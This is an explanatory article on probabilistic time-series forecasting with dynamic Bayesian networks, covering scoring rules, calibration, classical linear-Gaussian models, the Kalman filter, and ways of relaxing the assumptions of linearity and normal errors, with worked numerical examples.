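# Forecasting time series with nonparametric probabilistic networks, without assuming linear relations or normal errors

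## What is a probabilistic network over time, and how does it produce a forecast?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's noon temperature each day or a region's electricity use each hour. Forecasting means using the measurements so far to estimate what future ones may be. Classical statistical methods model the next value as a weighted sum of past values plus a random error, which they assume follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. A probabilistic network over time consists of a graph, whose arrows connect related variables, and a probability distribution for each variable given the variables that point to it. That distribution can be the classical weighted sum with a normal error, but it can also take a much less restricted form, which is why forecasters whose data don't fit the classical assumptions have been interested in these networks since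 the early 1990s.

### Lags, Markov order and predictive distributions

Statisticians usually treat a time series as one run of a random process that could have turned out differently. Quesada López (2023), in *Multivariate time-series modelling and forecasting with high-order dynamic Bayesian networks*, gives the example of Spanish olive oil, where the process is monthly production over a season and each season from 2015 to 2020 is one run.

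The gap between two points in a series, counted in steps, is a lag. In a daily series, yesterday is at lag 1 and the same weekday last week is at lag 7. The Markov order of a model is the number of past steps it uses to predict the next one. In a daily model of order 1, yesterday's values don't help predict tomorrow's once today's are known, while a model of order 7 uses the last seven days. Limiting the order is a simplifying assumption, made because the number of possible arrows out of the past would otherwise grow with the length of the series. Raising the order can still improve forecasts. When Quesada López forecast temperatures in an industrial furnace, the error fell as the order rose, until the networks began to overfit, that is, to reproduce chance patterns in the training data.

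A forecast can be a single best guess or a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible future values. A single guess is enough for some purposes. Alejandre, Larrañaga and Bielza (2026) point out in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* that a method that aims only to minimize squared error needs just the average outcome for given inputs, and can estimate that average without modelling the rest of the distribution. But a grid operator who wants to know the chance that demand will exceed capacity tomorrow needs a predictive distribution.

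### A network for one day, then for many

Take a cold region in winter, with two measurements a day: the average temperature T in degrees Celsius and the electricity demand D in gigawatts. Cold weather makes people turn on heaters, so for a single day one draws an arc from T to D. T is then a parent of D. Together with a distribution for T and a distribution for D given T, this is already a Bayesian network: a directed graph without cycles, plus one conditional distribution per variable given its parents (its node distribution). The probability of all the variables together is the product of these pieces:

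p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the single day this gives p(T, D) = p(T) p(D | T). Reversing the arrow gives p(D) p(T | D), which is the same joint distribution, so an arrow alone does not prove causation. People draw arrows from cause to effect because the resulting distributions are easier to think about.

With more variables, the product greatly reduces how many numbers must be estimated. Alejandre and colleagues note that a full distribution over ten yes/no variables takes more than a thousand numbers, but forty are enough if each variable has at most two parents.

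To bring in time, copy the pair (T, D) once per day. Each copy is a time slice. Arcs inside a slice are contemporaneous and arcs from an earlier slice to a later one are lagged. Dagum, Galper and Horvitz (2013), in *Dynamic Network Models for Forecasting*, a paper first published in 1992, drew both kinds in a model of American car sales in Japan, where the health of the car industry affects supply in the same month while this month's price affects supply in the next. For temperature and demand, three arcs will do:

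- a lagged arc from yesterday's temperature to today's, because weather persists;
- a lagged arc from yesterday's demand to today's, because habits and factory schedules persist;
- a contemporaneous arc from today's temperature to today's demand.

For three days the factorisation is

p(T₁, D₁, T₂, D₂, T₃, D₃) = p(T₁) p(D₁ | T₁) × p(T₂ | T₁) p(D₂ | D₁, T₂) × p(T₃ | T₂) p(D₃ | D₂, T₃)

and each further day adds another pair of factors of the same form. This is a dynamic Bayesian network. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, describes it as two small networks, one for the first slice and one that covers a pair of neighbouring slices, which one "unrolls" to whatever length the data have. The word "dynamic" refers to the system under study; the graph itself stays the same. The node distributions stay the same too, so a finite number of parameters serves a series of any length. The framework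 is broad enough to include older tools such as the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden state, Murphy notes.

The assumption that the node distributions stay fixed over time can fail. If half the region's households install heat pumps, the old link between temperature and demand is out of date. Dagum and colleagues expected influences outside the model to cause this sort of drift, and proposed keeping the arcs but re-estimating the probabilities as new observations come in.

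The missing arcs are as much a part of the model as the arcs that are drawn. Leaving out an arc from yesterday's demand to today's temperature means assuming that demand does not affect the weather, which seems safe. Leaving out an arc from yesterday's temperature to today's demand means assuming that yesterday's cold affects today's demand only through today's temperature and yesterday's demand. That is more doubtful, since walls hold heat, and a modeller who disagrees with the assumption can add the arc. A weekly pattern would require an arc from demand at lag 7, which would raise the Markov order from 1 to 7. Adding lagged arcs never creates a cycle, because they only run forward in time.

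Leaving out arcs reduces the number of probabilities the network needs. Suppose temperature and demand are each divided into ten bands. A table of tomorrow's pair given today's pair then has 100 rows with 99 free numbers in each, or 9,900 in total. With only the three arcs above, temperature needs 10 rows of 9 and demand needs 100 rows of 9, or 990 in total.

### Rolling the network forward

To forecast, one adds an empty slice for tomorrow, enters today's observations in today's slice, and computes the distribution of the empty nodes. Dagum and colleagues call this scrolling the model. Tomorrow's demand depends on tomorrow's temperature, which nobody has measured yet, so the calculation averages over it:

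p(Dₜ₊₁ | Dₜ, Tₜ) = ∫ p(Dₜ₊₁ | Dₜ, Tₜ₊₁) p(Tₜ₊₁ | Tₜ) dTₜ₊₁

Some made-up numbers show what comes out. Let both nodes be linear Gaussian, meaning a weighted sum of the parents plus a normal error:

Tₜ = 1 + 0.8 Tₜ₋₁ + error with standard deviation 2

Dₜ = 20 + 0.6 Dₜ₋₁ − 0.5 Tₜ + error with standard deviation 1

Suppose that today's temperature is 0 degrees and demand is 46 gigawatts. Tomorrow's temperature then has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Tomorrow's demand has mean 20 + 27.6 − 0.5 = 47.1. Its variance is 2, of which 1 comes from the error of the demand equation and 0.5² × 2² = 1 from uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature. The predictive distribution is therefore normal with mean 47.1 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. A 90% interval runs from 44.8 to 49.4, and the chance that demand will pass 50 gigawatts is about 2%.

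Half of that uncertainty comes from the weather. A contemporaneous arc improves a forecast only to the extent that the parent can be predicted, so a test that uses tomorrow's actual temperature will make the model look better than it would be in use.

Two days ahead, the same steps give a mean of 47.4 and a standard deviation of 2.08. The sliding-window procedure that Quesada López describes takes a shortcut. It enters the forecast values for tomorrow into the network as if someone had observed them, drops the oldest slice, and predicts one step again. In a linear model this gives the correct mean of 47.4, which is enough if you only need a best guess. But the second step ignores the uncertainty about tomorrow, so the standard deviation stays at 1.41. The predictive distribution is therefore too narrow, and a nominal 90% interval would contain the outcome only about 74% of the time.

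### What can sit at a node

The graph fixes which variables depend on which but leaves the form of the dependence open, so the three arcs did not require the two linear equations. Any of the following could go at the demand node without changing the arcs.

A probability table lists the chance of each band of demand today for each combination of yesterday's demand band and today's temperature band. It can represent a dependence of any shape, but it ignores differences within a band, and Quesada López warns that the table grows exponentially with the number of parents. A linear Gaussian equation needs four numbers here, three for the weighted sum and one for the spread of the errors. A nonparametric density takes its shape from the record of past days. For instance, a kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every past observation and averages the bumps.

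A parametric model has a fixed number of parameters. The linear Gaussian demand equation has four, whether it is fitted to a month of data or a century. (A table with fixed bands is also parametric in this strict sense, although its shape is free, because its number of entries never grows.) A nonparametric model has no such limit and can become more detailed as data accumulate. Despite its name, it still has settings to choose, such as the width of the bumps. A semiparametric network uses linear Gaussian distributions at some nodes and nonparametric ones at others. For example, temperature might keep its straight-line equation while demand gets a kernel estimate. Mixing them is useful because each kind has drawbacks. According to *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025), parametric models converge quickly to the truth but can err badly when the data depart from the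 shape they assume.

Each node's form is chosen separately but affects the whole network. If every node is linear Gaussian, the joint distribution of all the variables is multivariate normal, and the forecast at every horizon is a bell curve. With a nonparametric density at the demand node, the forecast can be lopsided or have two peaks, and the short sums above are no longer enough to compute it.

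The linear Gaussian equation bundles two assumptions that people often run together. Write demand as

Dₜ = m(Dₜ₋₁, Tₜ) + eₜ

where m is the average demand for given parents and e is the error around it. Linearity is a claim about m, that it is a weighted sum. Normality is a claim about e, that its distribution is a bell curve. (A further assumption usually comes along with normality, that the bell has the same width whatever the parents are.) Dagum and colleagues listed linearity and normality separately among the rigid assumptions that they wanted to leave behind.

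The assumptions of linearity and normality can fail separately. Over a full year, demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so m is U-shaped, but the errors around it may still be normal. In winter alone, m may be close to a straight line while the errors are skewed, because people switch to electric heaters when the gas supply fails and no opposite event cuts demand as sharply. A model with a flexible curve for m and normal errors drops only the linearity assumption, while a weighted sum with skewed errors drops only normality.

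Nonlinearity and non-normal errors are harder to tell apart in data. A straight line fitted to the U-shaped relation between temperature and demand leaves large positive residuals at both ends of the temperature range, so the residuals will look skewed even if the true errors are normal. A histogram of demand is an even worse guide, because it can have two humps, one for winter and one for spring, when the relation is linear and the errors are normal once the model includes temperature.

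### Scoring a predictive distribution

A point forecast is easy to score by its distance from the observed value. A predictive distribution is harder to score because it is a whole curve and only one value is observed. Two scores are standard for this comparison.

The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. If demand turns out to be 49.0 gigawatts, where the forecast above had a density of 0.114, its log score is −2.17. Higher is better here, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, add a minus sign so that lower is better. Both versions appear in the literature.

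The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with cumulative probabilities. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of a value of x or less. After the fact, the perfect F would have been a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast and that step:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For the outcome of 49.0 the score is 1.22. Its unit is that of the outcome, here gigawatts, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it reduces to the absolute error, which for a bare guess of 47.1 would be 1.9. An equivalent formula is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. That version is handy when the forecast consists of simulated values and has no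 density to look up.

Both scores are proper, which means that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution of the outcome. They differ in how they penalize imperfect forecasts. If a cold snap pushes demand to 54, the log score falls from −2.17 to −13.2, while the CRPS rises from 1.22 to 6.1. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the log score as harsh whenever the forecast density at the outcome is too low, even if the forecast was close overall. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, prefer the CRPS because it is more robust.

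Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of the forecast even if the forecast gave them hardly any probability. This matters for flexible networks, whose forecasts can have two peaks. For example, if a large smelter will either run tomorrow or stand idle, the forecast might have equal peaks at 42 and 50 gigawatts, each with a standard deviation of 1. An outcome of 50, right on a peak, gets a CRPS of 2.12. An outcome of 46, midway between the peaks, gets 1.72, which is better because a lower CRPS is better. The log scores are −1.6 for 50 and −8.9 for 46, so the log score favours the outcome on the peak, as most people would want. Du recommends that evaluators always include the log score. For nonparametric networks, that seems right to me only if they also include the CRPS, since a single bad day can decide a comparison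 of average log scores.

In density estimation studies, the same quantity is called log-likelihood. It is a forecast score only if the scored values come later than the data used to fit the model.

A forecaster also wants to know whether a method is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). If it is, demand should fall inside the 90% intervals on about 90% of days. A fuller check is to record, for each day, the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome (0.91 for the outcome of 49.0). Over many days these numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram of these numbers often means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, as with the sliding-window shortcut two days ahead. A hump means that they are too wide,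 and a triangle suggests bias.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed every round. The ideal forecaster knew that mean, while the climatological forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution. The unfocused forecaster blended the right distribution with one whose mean was off by 1 in a random direction, and Hamill's forecaster picked one of three faulty distributions at random. All four produced nearly flat histograms.

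| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |

The climatological forecaster resembles a network without lagged arcs. Its probabilities are calibrated overall, but they give no information specific to tomorrow. The four forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how narrow their distributions are, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Both scores measure calibration and sharpness together, and here they rank the forecasters in the same order.

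A forecast distribution can also have accurate coverage at one level and still have the wrong shape. In the same paper, a classical autoregressive model with normal errors made 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Errors that cluster near zero in steady weather and vary widely in gusts would produce that pattern.

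## Why do classical models assume linear relations and normal errors, and what is lost when they are wrong?

The wind-speed forecasts came from an autoregressive model, the standard classical model for a single series. The next value is a weighted sum of the last p values plus an error:

xₜ = c + a₁xₜ₋₁ + … + aₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Statisticians abbreviate the autoregressive model to AR(p), where p is the Markov order. In the textbook version, the errors are independent and all come from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

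A vector autoregression, or VAR, treats several series together. Each variable is a weighted sum of the recent past of every variable, and the errors of different variables may be correlated within a time step. The temperature and demand network becomes a VAR if one substitutes its temperature equation into its demand equation:

Tₜ = 1 + 0.8 Tₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Dₜ = 19.5 + 0.6 Dₜ₋₁ − 0.4 Tₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − 0.5 uₜ)

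Here u and v are the errors of the two original equations. A correlation of −0.71 between the two errors replaces the contemporaneous arc, and the forecast is unchanged. Any dynamic Bayesian network whose variables are all observed and whose nodes are all linear Gaussian reduces to a VAR in this way.

A linear state-space model adds an unobserved quantity, such as the true position of a ship, that evolves by a linear equation with its own error. The measurements are a linear function of this quantity plus measurement noise.

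### What the two assumptions make easy

Take the AR(1) model xₜ₊₁ = 0.8 xₜ + eₜ₊₁ with error variance 1, and suppose that today's value is 5. Substituting the equation into itself k times gives

xₜ₊ₖ = 0.8ᵏ xₜ + eₜ₊ₖ + 0.8 eₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ eₜ₊₁

so the forecast mean is 5 × 0.8ᵏ. The variance is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …, with k terms.

| Steps ahead | Mean | Variance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
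| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.36 to 5.64 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.64 | 1.09 to 5.31 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 0.21 to 4.91 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 2.75 | −2.19 to 3.26 |
| Long run | 0 | 2.78 | −2.74 to 2.74 |

The means and variances follow from linearity and would be the same for any independent errors with variance 1. The intervals also depend on the errors being normal, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so a mean and a variance describe the whole predictive distribution at every horizon.

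Normal distributions also stay normal under two other operations that forecasting relies on: marginalising, which means averaging over an unobserved variable, and conditioning, which means taking account of a variable's observed value. In the example network, tomorrow's temperature and demand are jointly normal with means 1 and 47.1, variances 4 and 2, and covariance −2. If tomorrow's thermometer fails but demand turns out to be 49.0, the temperature is then normal with mean 1 + (−2/2)(49.0 − 47.1) = −0.9 and variance 4 − (−2)²/2 = 2. With most other distributions, the same calculation requires an integral that nobody can solve on paper.

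Normal errors also make estimation convenient. The log density of a normal error e with variance σ² is −e²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not involve the weights. Summed over the data, this means that the weights that make the data most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate) are the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, maximum likelihood would minimize the sum of absolute errors, and there would be no general formula for the weights.

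For an autoregression, the least-squares weights depend only on the autocorrelations, meaning the correlations between values a given number of steps apart. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993), in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, give the formulas, known as the Yule–Walker equations. For order 2 they are

a₁ + A(1) a₂ = A(1)

A(1) a₁ + a₂ = A(2)

where A(k) is the autocorrelation at lag k. If A(1) is 0.8 and A(2) is 0.64, the solution is a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0, which is the AR(1) model above. If A(2) is only 0.5, the weights become 1.11 and −0.39. The fitted weights take nothing else from the data, so any feature of a series that leaves the autocorrelations alone has no effect on them.

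Linear models also have few parameters. A VAR of order 1 for temperature and demand needs nine: two intercepts, four weights and three error variances and covariances. The unrestricted table with ten bands per variable needed 9,900. This advantage shrinks as variables and lags are added. With ten variables and seven lags of each, a VAR has 700 weights, 10 intercepts and 55 error variances and covariances, or 765 parameters in total. Two years of daily records would provide only about 7,300 measurements for estimating them.

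The central limit theorem also gives a reason to expect normal errors, since the sum of many small independent influences is roughly normal. Normal errors are therefore plausible for the total demand of a million households, but much less so when one influence outweighs the rest, such as the smelter that either runs or stands idle.

### Wold's theorem

The best theoretical case for linear models is a theorem of the Swedish statistician Herman Wold. It applies to any series that is stationary, in the sense that its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. After subtracting the mean, one can write such a series as

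xₜ = eₜ + b₁eₜ₋₁ + b₂eₜ₋₂ + … + dₜ

where the errors e are uncorrelated with each other and have the same variance, and the squares of the weights b have a finite sum. The component d is deterministic in a narrow sense: a linear combination of past values predicts it exactly, as with a pure sine wave. Analysts often take it to be zero, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes. For the AR(1) example d is zero and the weights are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on.

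This form uses past errors, which nobody observes directly. Forecasters can often invert it, writing the series as a weighted sum of its own past values plus a new error. The result is an autoregression, possibly of infinite order, which they cut off at some lag. *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?* (2020) gives the argument for several series at once, where the result is a VAR. The inversion fails for xₜ = eₜ + b eₜ₋₁ when b is at least 1 in absolute value, and *From Least Squares to Signal Processing and Particle Filtering* (2017) warns that analysts can create this case by differencing a series (replacing values by their changes) too many times.

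So every stationary series without a deterministic component has a linear form. This doesn't justify using linear models everywhere, because the errors in that form are only guaranteed to be uncorrelated, meaning that no straight line helps to predict one from another. They may still be dependent, so that one error helps to predict another in a nonlinear way. Theiler and colleagues point out that the theorem covers even chaotic series that contain no randomness, and that the errors it produces may contain nonlinear deterministic structure.

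The two classical assumptions belong together because jointly normal variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. If all the values of a stationary series are jointly normal, the best forecast, linear or not, is a weighted sum of past values, so a linear model loses nothing. Without joint normality, Wold's theorem guarantees only that the best linear forecast captures all the linear dependence on past values, and a nonlinear forecast may be more accurate.

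### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the standard forecasting method for state-space models. *Deriving the One-dimensional Case*, a textbook page for statisticians, works through the simplest version. A hidden state follows xₜ = θxₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and the measurement is yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where the errors w and v have variances τ² and σ². The network for this model is a chain of hidden nodes, each with an arc to its own measurement.

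Suppose that the current estimate of the state is m, with variance P. Each time step then has four parts:

1. Forecast the state. Its mean is m⁻ = θm and its variance is P⁻ = θ²P + τ².
2. Forecast the measurement. Its mean is also m⁻, and its variance is P⁻ + σ².
3. Compute the gain, K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + σ²), which is the share of the forecast variance that comes from the state rather than from the measurement noise.
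4. When the measurement y arrives, move the estimate to m⁻ + K(y − m⁻) and reduce its variance to (1 − K)P⁻.

With θ = 0.8, both error variances equal to 1 and a state known to be exactly 5, the forecast state is 4 with variance 1, so the gain is 0.5. If the instrument then reads 2, the new estimate is 3, halfway between forecast and reading, with variance 0.5. The next forecast is 2.4 with variance 1.32, and the gain rises to 0.57 and soon settles near 0.58. The filter can discard old measurements because the mean and variance contain everything in them that matters for later forecasts.

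This derivation uses normality throughout, both when it averages over the unknown state to forecast and when it conditions on the measurement. The textbook page calls the normal distribution a "working model" that statisticians generally don't believe. The filter itself doesn't need normal errors, though this has caused a good deal of confusion. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (Uhlmann and Julier, 2022) collects more than a dozen quotations that could give newcomers the impression that it does. Uhlmann and Julier explain that Kalman derived his filter by minimizing squared error, and mentioned only in a corollary that with normal errors the mean and variance describe the exact distribution of the state. Ho and Lee derived the filter from Bayes' rule in 1964, and their derivation later became the standard one in textbooks. It requires complete knowledge of every error distribution, whereas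 the squared-error derivation needs only means and covariances, and an upper bound on the covariances is enough.

Without an assumption of normality, the filter is guaranteed to be optimal in mean squared error only among linear estimators, although Uhlmann and Julier call it optimal without that restriction. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains that no unbiased estimator beats the filter when the noise is normal, but a nonlinear one may when it is not. In an extreme example, the state is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor's reading is always off by exactly +10 or −10, each half the time. The noise variance is 100, so the gain is 1/101, and a reading of 10.7 moves the filter's estimate only from 0 to 0.11. Anyone who knows the two possible errors can tell that the state is almost certainly 0.7, since the only alternative is 20.7.

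Realistic gains are smaller. *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Non-Gaussian Measurement Noise via Dynamic Programming* (Yoosefian Nooshabadi and Lessard, 2025) keeps the state equation linear and its errors normal but allows non-normal measurement noise. In the paper's simulations, a nonlinear estimator had a lower root mean squared error than the Kalman filter, with modest extra computation.

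### A series that looks like noise to a linear model

To see what the assumption of linearity can cost on its own, take a series with no random errors at all:

xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ²

Values that start between −1 and 1 stay there. From 0.3 the series runs 0.82, −0.34, 0.76, −0.16, 0.95. We draw the starting value from the stationary distribution, which the equation leaves unchanged. Its density is 1/(π√(1 − x²)), which is U-shaped, with most of the probability near −1 and 1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.5. Yan and Beck (2020), in *Distinguished correlation properties of Chebyshev dynamical systems and their generalisations*, study the same equation with the sign of x flipped.

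Their formulas also show that the autocorrelation is zero at every lag. Because the equation squares x, a start at 0.3 and a start at −0.3 lead to the same future. The two starts are equally likely, so their contributions cancel in the average of today's value times any later value.

Because every autocorrelation is zero, the Yule–Walker equations give zero weights at any order. The best linear forecast is therefore 0, with an error variance of 0.5, no matter how long the record is. In Wold's representation, the series is identical to its sequence of errors. A forecaster who looked only at the autocorrelations would conclude that there was nothing to predict, even though today's value determines tomorrow's exactly.

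The dependence appears in averages of products of more than two factors. For example, the average of xₜ² times xₜ₊₁ is −0.25, but it would be 0 if the values were independent. Yan and Beck show that this family has the fewest such nonzero averages in a broad class of smooth chaotic maps, so it is about as close to noise as a smooth deterministic rule of this kind can be.

Knowing the true equation helps only with short-range forecasts. Errors in the starting value roughly double at each step on average, so forecasts from a value measured to three decimals are useful for about ten steps. After that, the best possible forecast is the U-shaped stationary distribution.

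Most real series are less extreme, but the same problem is common. Electricity demand, for example, has a U-shaped relation to temperature. If heating and cooling raised demand equally, a straight line fitted to demand against temperature would be flat, and temperature would seem useless as a predictor. A forecaster who suspects the shape can still use a linear model by adding the square of temperature as a predictor. Adding xₜ² likewise makes the series above perfectly predictable, because it is linear in xₜ². It is hard to know which transformation to add, especially when several parents interact.

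Nonlinearity is hard to detect from data. One method that Theiler and colleagues examine compares the real series with artificial ones that have the same autocorrelations but no nonlinear structure. To make the artificial series, they split the real one into waves of different frequencies, keep the strength of each wave, shift the waves at random and add them up again. A statistic that differs clearly between the real and artificial series counts as evidence of nonlinearity. A second method checks whether nonlinear forecasts have smaller errors than linear ones. Both methods tend to give false alarms when a series remains correlated with its own distant past. For that reason, Theiler and colleagues were inclined to dismiss their initial evidence of nonlinearity in one data set from the Santa Fe Institute's time series competition.

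### Linear dynamics with errors that are not normal

The errors can be non-normal even when the equation is linear. For example, each error could come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5. Its mean would be 0 and its variance 2² + 0.5² = 4.25.

The best single normal approximation has the same mean and variance as the true mixture, so it peaks at 0. It gives a probability of 19% to errors between −0.5 and 0.5, but only about 0.1% of errors fall in that range. Its average log score is −2.14, against −1.42 for the true mixture. The loss is about 0.72 nats per observation (a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms), so the true distribution typically gives the outcome about twice as much density as the approximation does.

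In the AR(1) model with weight 0.8 and a current value of 5, the forecast mean is still 4 when the errors cluster near −2 and 2, and no other point forecast has a smaller expected squared error. But tomorrow's value will almost certainly be near 2 or 6, so 4 is a poor guess for a forecaster who wants a likely value.

When errors have heavy tails, a model that assumes they are normal underestimates the chance of extreme errors. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, looks like a somewhat pointed bell curve, but it produces an error of more than five standard deviations about once in 309 observations, compared with about once in 1.7 million for a normal distribution. In a daily series, an error that large would occur in most years under the t distribution, but only once in nearly 5,000 years under the normal.

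The table shows how often the outcome falls inside the one-step-ahead forecast intervals of a linear model with normal errors and the correct variance.

| Stated coverage | Series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ² | Two-humped errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 11% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.7% | 93% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Checking only the 90% interval would miss most of the problems that heavy tails cause. The wind-speed forecasts had a milder version of the same pattern.

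In all three cases the point forecast is still the best linear one, and the model's estimate of its average squared error is still correct. When the relation is linear and the errors are independent, it is the best point forecast of any kind, whatever the shape of the errors. But intervals, tail risks and the probabilities of particular events are no longer reliable, because they depend on the shape of the distribution. Uhlmann and Julier make the same point about the Kalman filter, which without normality cannot give the probability that a position estimate lies within one metre of the truth. The grid operator who worries about capacity needs this kind of probability, which cannot be calculated from a mean and variance alone.

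### The classical repairs

Statisticians have known about these failures for decades and have developed a fix for each, but most fixes relax one assumption and leave the others in place.

**Threshold autoregression** relaxes linearity. It divides the range of some past value into regimes and uses a different linear equation in each. With one threshold r the model is

xₜ₊₁ = c₁ + a₁xₜ + eₜ₊₁ if xₜ ≤ r, and xₜ₊₁ = c₂ + a₂xₜ + eₜ₊₁ if xₜ > r

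The statistician Howell Tong introduced threshold models, which he dates to 1978 in *Threshold models in time series analysis* (2013). By joining linear pieces, these models produce behaviour that no single linear equation can. *A Note on Threshold Principle, Artificial Neural Network Connections and Econometric Legacy* (2026) lists asymmetry, self-sustaining cycles, chaos and sudden jumps as examples.

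It works very well on the series on which the linear model failed. With a threshold at 0, the best pair of lines is 1.43 + 2.24x for negative x and 1.43 − 2.24x for positive x. The error variance drops from 0.5 to 0.025, so the two lines explain 95% of the variance, none of which a single line could explain. The example favors this method a little, because the parabola turns exactly at the threshold.

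A common test case is the record of lynx trapped in Canada from 1821 to 1934, which has a cycle of roughly ten years. *Combining domain knowledge and statistical models in time series analysis* recounts the attempts to model it. The statistician Patrick Moran fitted an AR(2) model to the logarithms of the counts, partly because taking logarithms makes their distribution more symmetric. Transforming the data first is the simplest remedy when a model's assumptions don't hold. Tong later used a threshold model. In one-step forecasts it did better than projection pursuit regression, a flexible nonparametric method, while another group found neural networks as good or better. So a nonparametric method doesn't always beat a well-chosen nonlinear parametric model, at least on a record of 114 values.

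The threshold idea also applies to data that are not time series. The 2026 note lists the regressogram, which John Tukey proposed in 1961, among its forerunners. A regressogram divides a predictor's range into bins and averages the outcome in each. If the number of bins grows with the amount of data, this is a simple nonparametric estimate. But a threshold model with two or three regimes usually still assumes normal errors, and someone has to choose the number of regimes and the variable that switches between them.

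**GARCH models** relax the assumption that the errors always have the same spread. The name stands for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity; heteroscedasticity means unequal variance. Tim Bollerslev proposed them in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982, and they are common in finance, where calm and turbulent periods alternate. In the usual version, the variance of the next error depends on the last error and the last variance:

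σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + αe²ₜ + βσ²ₜ

With ω = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the long-run variance is 1. If today's variance is 1 and today's error is 3, tomorrow's variance is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the 90% interval widens from ±1.64 to ±2.21. If today's error is 0 instead, the interval narrows to ±1.56.

GARCH errors are uncorrelated but not independent, which Wold's theorem allows. The size of an error depends on past errors but its sign doesn't, so the linear point forecast remains the best one and only the width of the interval needs correcting. GARCH doesn't model curved relations. In its basic version, the next error is still normal given the past, so its distribution can't be skewed or have two peaks. GARCH can also be combined with thresholds. *Threshold Models in Time Series Analysis* (Tong, 2010) reviews thirty years of threshold models and ends with research on threshold volatility, where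 the variance has its own regimes.

**Dynamic generalized linear models** replace the normal distribution of the measurements with another named distribution. They suit counts, proportions and waiting times, for which a normal distribution can give probability to impossible values. For example, if 25 machines each work independently on a given day with probability 0.9, the number that work has mean 22.5 and standard deviation 1.5. A normal forecast with those values puts about 5% of its probability above 25.

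*Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2013) works out such models for a dozen distributions. A hidden state evolves linearly, as in the Kalman filter. A fixed function, the link, connects a weighted sum of the state's components to the mean of the measurement. For a proportion, the link is usually the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value while the mean stays between 0 and 1.

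The exact update has no closed form, so the method approximates it. Suppose the linear forecast for the log odds has mean 0 and variance 0.2. The method represents the probability with a beta distribution (a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1) and chooses its parameters to match this mean and variance, which gives 10 and 10. If 20 of 25 machines then work, Bayes' rule adds the 20 successes and 5 failures to these parameters, giving 30 and 15 and a mean probability of two thirds. The method then converts the result into a new mean and variance for the hidden state and repeats the cycle.

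Triantafyllopoulos illustrates this with eleven years of quarterly counts of successes, each out of 25 trials, with a clear seasonal pattern. The one-step forecasts follow the data closely in a plot, which is encouraging, but the example doesn't compare them with a rival forecast. The method also relies on the forecaster to choose the right distribution in advance, and none of the usual choices for a continuous measurement would fit the two-humped errors.

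**Bootstrap intervals** drop the assumption of normal errors without assuming another distribution. The forecaster fits a linear model, collects its past errors, and adds each of them to the new point forecast. The results form the predictive distribution. To forecast several steps ahead, one must simulate, drawing a past error at random for each step. With the two-humped errors and a current value of 5, about half of the results cluster around 2 and half around 6, matching the true distribution. The 90% interval narrows from 0.6–7.4 to 1.4–6.6.

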